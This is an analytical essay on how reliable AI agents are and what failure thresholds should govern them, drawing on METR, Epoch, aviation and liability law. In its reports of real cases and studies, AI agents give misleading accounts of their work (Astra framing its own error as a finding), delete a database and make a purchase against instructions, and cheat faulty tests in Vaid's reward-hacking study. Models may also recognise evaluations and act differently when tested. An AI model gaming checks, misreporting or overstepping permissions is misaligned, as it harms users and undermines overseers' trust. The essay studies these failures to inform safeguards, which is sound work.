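METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can do. It pays skilled people to attempt each task and records how long they take when they succeed. It then fits a curve to each agent's results to estimate how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed four times in five. Both horizons refer to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people when they succeed.

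In a report published in May 2026, METR estimated that the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Both estimates have wide ranges, from 5 to 61 hours for the 50% horizon and from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes for the 80% horizon. METR judged that companies' unreleased models probably had a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more and an 80% horizon of 3 to 4 hours.

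The agent fails half the time on twelve-hour tasks, the figure that attracts attention, so someone needs to check everything it does. Even on tasks of an hour and a half, it fails one time in five. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

A rough calculation suggests how low that horizon might be. METR's type of curve relates the odds of failure to a power of the task's length. If success is 50% at 12 hours and 80% at an eighth of that, then for a task of $t$ hours

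$$\frac{1-p}{p} = \left(\frac{t}{12}\right)^{2/3}$$

Setting $p$ to 99% gives a task length of about 44 seconds. If the risk of failure is instead assumed to be the same for every minute of a task, the length is about four minutes when calculated from the 80% horizon and about ten minutes when calculated from the 50% horizon. All three figures are calculated rather than measured, but they are far below 12 hours.

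METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and it expects similar trends at higher levels of reliability. If so, the 99% horizon is also growing exponentially, but by the first calculation it would have to double about ten times to reach 12 hours.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives good reason to distrust the curve for short tasks. It reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. If an agent fails too often at half-hour tasks, splitting them into five-minute ones may therefore help little.

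The tasks are also easier to judge than most work because they are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had been scored as successes. METR has people to review suspicious runs, but when an agent works unsupervised, there may be only an automatic check like the one that passed those runs.

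By January 2026, METR (2026) had relatively few tasks left that the latest models couldn't do, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. In June, it couldn't find an upper limit for Mythos 5. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described capabilities as getting harder to measure. Harder tasks will help METR find out what agents can do at their best, but to learn how often agents fail at easy tasks, it would need a large number of easy tasks. Even passing all 228 tasks in Fithian's data would have shown only that an agent's failure rate on such tasks is below about 1.3%.

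### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested agents on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about the same background information as a new employee. Each model got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

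Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to people. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues regard this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had submitted it. Someone still has to find and fix each mistake, which can take much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

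Astra's mistakes can be hard to find. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The report could have seemed sound to a reader who didn't check the settings.

When Epoch tested newer models in November, none of the six met the standard for employees on any task, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. If the two rounds of tests are comparable, Claude improved by 17 points in a month and GPT did not improve.

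Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which counts against letting an agent approve its own work.

These results are strong evidence that the agents couldn't replace Epoch's researchers, but weaker evidence about office work in general. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, a model that failed them all might still succeed at up to 24% of similar tasks. Epoch also removes tasks that models have learned to do, which keeps the scores down. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.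 Success "most of the time" is far below what a clinic or an airline would accept, but a bad chart is easy to spot and redo.

### Agents at work

Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants became popular despite their errors because a programmer normally reviews their work before it takes effect. An agent that answers customers or runs overnight has no such reviewer, so its errors reach the outside world. In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

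Companies let agents change their code and live systems anyway, but can't trace what the agents do or stop them quickly, according to a Palo Alto Networks survey reported in *AI agents are joyriding through production environments* (Wagner, 2026). Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so it benefits if companies find this alarming. But if the survey is even roughly right, many companies couldn't calculate their agents' failure rate, because they can't reliably connect a mistake to the agent that made it. Counting how often users interrupt an agent would be a poor substitute, for much the same reasons that disengagement counts were for self-driving cars.

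Two cases from 2025 show that an agent can do damage even when its tools work and its instructions are clear. An AI assistant from Replit, a company that makes programming tools, deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, made a purchase without the user confirmation it was supposed to get.

In both cases, the agent could do something it was supposed to do only with permission. No technical barrier stopped the Replit assistant from deleting the database when it disregarded the instruction. Operator's purchase went through without the user's approval, so the payment system can't have required it. A more capable model might make such mistakes less often, but removing the assistant's power to delete live data and making the payment system require the user's approval would have prevented these two however the models behaved.

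Cases like these don't provide a failure rate, because nobody has published how many databases Replit's assistant handled safely or how many purchases Operator made correctly. Most people also never hear about an agent's smaller mistakes. Even the company that paid a wrong $20 refund may not notice it.

Consumers can now give agents similar powers over their own affairs. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through accounts that users connect, and OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December 2026, according to Fortune. An agent that took ten actions a day and got 99% of them right would make about 36 mistakes a year in its owner's name. Most might be clumsy emails that the owner doesn't mind, but one could be a non-refundable flight to the wrong city.

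## Which thresholds would fit AI agents?

A company might let an AI agent handle 1,000 customer accounts a day. The agent answers messages, issues refunds and deletes the accounts of people who want to leave, and nobody checks its work in time to stop a mistake. Separate failure limits for each degree of harm, as in aviation, make more sense here than a single success rate, which would count a clumsy email as much as a wrongly deleted account.

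The limits also have to reflect reversibility, since a company can often undo an agent's mistakes, whereas nobody can undo a plane crash. One way to set them is to decide how much harm per account to tolerate from each kind of error, and divide that by the harm one error does:

$$\text{tolerable rate} = \frac{\text{tolerable harm per account}}{\text{harm from one error}}$$

At five cents per account for each kind of error, and with invented figures for the harm, the limits are:

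| Error | Harm from one error | Reversible? | Tolerable rate | At 1,000 accounts a day | Error-free accounts needed to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy or confusing email | $5 | Yes | 1 in 100 | Ten a day | 300 (seven hours) |
| Wrong refund | $50 | Partly | 1 in 1,000 | One a day | 3,000 (three days) |
| Email that reveals one customer's data to another | $5,000 | No | 1 in 100,000 | One every 100 days | 300,000 (ten months) |
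| Permanent deletion of the wrong account | $50,000 | No | 1 in 1 million | One every 2.7 years | 3 million (eight years) |

The harm has to include what customers lose. A company that counted only its own losses would probably tolerate far more leaked data.

By the rule of three, the first two limits take hours or days to confirm, provided someone checks every account in the sample. Confirming the last requires 3 million accounts without a wrong deletion, which would take about eight years, and one wrong deletion raises the requirement to 4.7 million. A company with a thousand times as many customers could finish in three days, but at the same error rate it would wrongly delete an account every day, so it would need a stricter limit and more evidence.

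Agents are much cheaper to simulate than trucks, and the company could send its agent 3 million made-up requests within days. But as with driving, simulation doesn't test situations that nobody thought to include.

### Cheaper than proof

The company can avoid most of this testing by making a wrong deletion harder to carry out or easier to undo. The simplest way is to have the agent only prepare deletions and leave an employee to carry them out, which would be about five a day if one account in 200 involves a deletion. The company could also let the agent send email only to the address on the account. This would prevent some leaks, though the agent could still paste another customer's details into an email.

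*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a control of this kind for agents that run commands on computers. The control sorts actions into classes, 13 of which always need a person's approval, however good the agent's record. These include running downloaded code and reading stored passwords. In a test, an agent tried one of these actions in 23 of 53 runs, and the control stopped all 23. With so few attempts, the true share it stops could still be as low as 85%.

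The company could also delay erasure. If its system hid a deleted account for 30 days before erasing it, a wrong deletion would do about as much harm as a wrong refund, provided the owner noticed in time, and the company would need 3,000 clean accounts instead of 3 million. Owners are more likely to notice if the system alerts them through a channel the agent doesn't control. A delay is less useful for email, because holding a message for ten minutes achieves nothing unless someone reads it before it goes out.

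The company could also have a person review deletions and nothing else. If the agent proposes a wrong deletion in one of every 10,000 accounts, a reviewer working alone would have to catch 99 out of 100 to meet the limit. With a 30-day delay as well, an ordinary reviewer is good enough. If the reviewer misses one wrong deletion in ten, and the owner fails to notice one in 20, the rate of permanent losses is

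$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{2{,}000{,}000}$$

The company can check most of this quickly. It can check the agent's own error rate in a month, over 30,000 accounts handled without an error. To check the reviewer's error rate, it can plant about 30 wrong deletions, which is enough if the reviewer catches them all.

As with two aircraft control channels, the multiplication understates the risk if the safeguards share a weakness. A reviewer can easily approve a wrong deletion if the account looks abandoned, and the owner of such an account is unlikely to notice that it has gone. The company should therefore plant some wrong deletions of that type.

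A clean record under review is limited evidence that an agent can be left unsupervised. By default, the software described in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* stops reviewing an eligible class of action after ten clean approvals. Ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, and the paper argues that its own default is 3 to 15 times too permissive. The record may also not carry over to unsupervised operation, as with test miles driven with an operator in the cab.

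*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 695 incidents and casts more doubt on approval steps. It found some failures that an approval step would miss and others that benchmarks would miss. What users could see, stop and undo depended on how a company had set up the agent as well as on the model. This is a good reason to apply a threshold to the whole setup, including backups and refund caps.

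Incident records don't yet show how much requiring approval helps. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) sorts cases by how independently the agent acted. Of its incidents in the wild, all 17 with fully autonomous agents had actual consequences, compared with 24 of 35 with semi-autonomous ones. Only one involved an agent that needed approval, too few to compare.

### What each standard would demand

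In addition to the limits in the table, aviation's rules would require that no single failure could cause the worst harm. For example, one wrong output from the model could not be enough to permanently erase an account. A second copy of the same model would be a weak backup because, like three computers running identical software, both copies could fail in the same way at the same time.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want regulators to apply aviation's approach to AI in general. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers, and statistical tests would then show whether a system stays within that limit. Separating the value judgement from the measurement is sensible because it stops a developer from choosing a limit its product happens to meet.

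The measurement is harder to transfer to agents. The tool Levy and Perl recommend makes small random changes to an input, records how confident the system is in its most likely wrong answer, and usually fits a normal curve to estimate how often the system would give that answer. They demonstrate it on an automatic braking system, which has few possible outputs, whereas an agent may choose among countless sentences and commands. Testing against a limit of one in a million also depends on the far end of the curve, where a small error in the curve's shape can make the estimate wrong by a large factor. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normal curve doesn't always fit.

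A medical regulator would want a trial in which the company locked the agent's software, set pass marks and ran the agent on real requests alongside its staff, with the agent's decisions hidden until experts had graded the cases. A trial with 200 fraudulent refund requests would measure the share the agent catches about as precisely as the IDx-DR trial measured sensitivity. For safeguards on agents, *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) similarly recommends that developers derive thresholds from a hazard analysis, then use recorded or simulated tasks to check how often the safeguard blocks safe actions and misses unsafe ones. The paper gives its own thresholds only as illustrations.

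The robotaxi standard would require the agent to make fewer errors than the people it replaces. Most companies probably don't know how often their customer service staff get a refund wrong, but they could find out by auditing a sample. If staff make a wrong refund in one of every 200 accounts and the agent does so half as often, showing the difference would take about 3,800 accounts, or four days' work. The same comparison is impractical for rare errors. If staff permanently deleted the wrong account once in a million, showing that the agent halves that rate would take 52 years.

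A safety case, as used for driverless trucks, could combine all this evidence. The company would have to support claims such as "staff can restore any deleted account for 30 days" and "no customer can receive more than $200 in a week without approval". Engineers can test both claims without measuring the model's reliability, and neither depends on which model the company uses.

Princeton University researchers also support borrowing from aviation. They recommend minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before companies deploy agents, and incident reporting afterwards. They would demand much less of a coding assistant whose user reviews its output than of an agent that runs a database. They consider a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures unacceptable for work like the database agent's.

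*What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an IEEE Spectrum article by a former safety adviser to NHTSA, applies lessons from driverless cars to AI in general. It argues that both need constant maintenance and fail in ways that are hard to predict, so regulators should set operating boundaries and issue permits. The article covers events only up to 2023, before most of the evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Its case for boundaries still holds, as the closed freeway lanes showed. But requiring a permit for every agent that answers customers would be excessive, since most of the mistakes cost a few dollars.

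### Where the comparison breaks down

A company can't control what customers write to its agent the way Aurora can keep its trucks off icy roads. Even familiar requests can produce new behaviour. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes to a prompt made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. The company can control what the agent is able to do, so the agent's operating domain is best defined by its powers, such as refunding up to $50 on orders from the past 90 days.

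Frequent new models are a bigger problem for agents than software updates are for cars. Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. If the company adopted a new model every month, each would handle about 30,000 accounts before being replaced. A clean record over that many accounts supports a limit of one in 10,000, which is a hundred times too loose for permanent deletions. The company could reasonably repeat the short tests for each new model and rely on the undo period and the refund cap for lasting assurance.

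A failure rate measured on ordinary requests does not predict how often an agent will fail under attack. The rule of three works only if future cases resemble past ones, but a fraudster can try hundreds of messages until one produces an improper refund, then send it from a thousand accounts. An error that occurred once in a million ordinary requests would then occur almost every time. Levy and Perl deliberately leave attackers out of their certificate, following aviation, which treats failures as random events. Their certificate might still be useful for an agent that only reads internal reports, but an agent that reads email from strangers also needs limits that hold whatever the message contains, such as a daily cap on total refunds.

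A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. If they do, a clean record in simulation may not carry over to work with real customers, and running more simulations won't fix that. Checking random samples of real work helps if the agent can't tell which cases someone will check.

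### Errors that spread between agents

Companies often run many agents that read each other's work, so one agent's mistake can change what the next one does. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems that each included one faulty test that correct code would always fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these rules to pass.

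Most of the 20,111 agents ran on the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave them a shared record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching the cheat only partly stopped it from spreading. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Agents can still learn how to break the rule from a failed attempt left in a shared record.

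The timing of warnings made a large difference. After an honest agent had warned the team, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. Vaid suggests warning agents before accepting any code, and accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem, so cheating didn't always persist.

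The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. By the rule of three, its rate of cheating could still be as high as 3.6%, which is far below 94%. All the tasks were programming problems of one type, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often this happens in real companies.

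They do cast doubt on the popular safeguard of having one agent check another. If two agents each approve one improper refund in 100 and their errors are independent, both will approve the same one only once in 10,000. But if the second sees the first one's approval and goes along with it 94% of the time (Vaid's figure, used here only as an illustration), both will approve one in 106, so the second agent adds almost no protection. The company could reduce this danger by hiding the first agent's verdict and using a different model for the check.

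### A safety case under outside review

Anthropic has gone further than most AI companies in publishing something like a safety case. In one part of its 186-page risk report from August 2026, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, is unlikely. It makes eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from less pervasive kinds.

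The company rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February. It attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In three of these, models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The method deserves some credit because these incidents raised the rating, if only by one step.

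Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR then reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

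The reviewers therefore accepted the conclusion but not much of the argument for it, and their own reason for accepting it stops holding as models improve. The company with 1,000 accounts a day has the same problem. An argument that the agent isn't clever enough to misuse its access may fail with the next model, while an argument that it has no permission to erase anything still holds, as long as the agent can't get around that restriction.

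Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. METR got much more access for another assessment, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. But according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so the public can't check most of the reasons for METR's published conclusions.

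Outside reviewers can still disagree with the company in public. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in mid-July but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold by then. Anthropic had concluded that it hadn't. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion on the same subject and expected the company to revise the public version.

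These reviews concern catastrophes, and a retailer doesn't need a 186-page document before letting an agent issue refunds. But the retailer relies on the developer's claims about how the model behaves, and it has even less access to the evidence than METR had.

### What the law requires

European Union law comes closest to a general reliability requirement. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life, but it specifies no figure. Levy and Perl found that no other major framework specifies one either, and they cite a legal scholar's objection that developers largely certify their own compliance. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law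 Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Even then, the accuracy duty would probably not apply to the refund agent, because the Act's high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement but not ordinary customer service. The US Congress had passed no binding AI law by early 2026, according to Levy and Perl.

General liability law will probably matter more to a customer whose account has disappeared. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the new Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on defective products, which counts software as a product. It lets people claim compensation for the destruction of private data without proving that anyone was negligent.

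### When liability and insurance are enough

For low-stakes agents, there is a good case for letting the company set the threshold and pay for the mistakes. It already bears the cost of improper refunds, so it has a financial reason to fix the agent or switch it off if it gets worse. It also knows its customers better than a regulator does. By the invented figures above, one wrong refund a day causes $50 of harm, which wouldn't pay for much regulatory review.

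Courts can also handle simple cases without AI-specific laws. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages after its website chatbot misinformed a customer about a discounted fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Liability worked here because the customer knew about the mistake, could prove it and could identify who should pay. A customer whose data went to a stranger may never find out. A customer who is wrongly denied a $20 refund probably won't sue, so a company could profit from an agent that refuses too often. Even if regulators set no maximum rate for these errors, they may need to require companies to keep records and check samples of them.

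Insurance can cover losses too large for one company, but it is harder to provide when companies share a model. An insurer with 1,000 client companies, each with a 1% chance per year of an agent failure that costs $1 million, should expect to pay an average of about $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, it would rarely pay more than $20 million in a year. If all the clients use the same model and fail together, it pays nothing in most years but has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion.

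Insurers would also struggle to set a price, because incident registries don't record how many tasks agents complete safely. Insurers could require clients to report those counts as a condition of cover. They could also require a 30-day undo period and a daily cap on refunds, both of which an inspector can verify in an afternoon.
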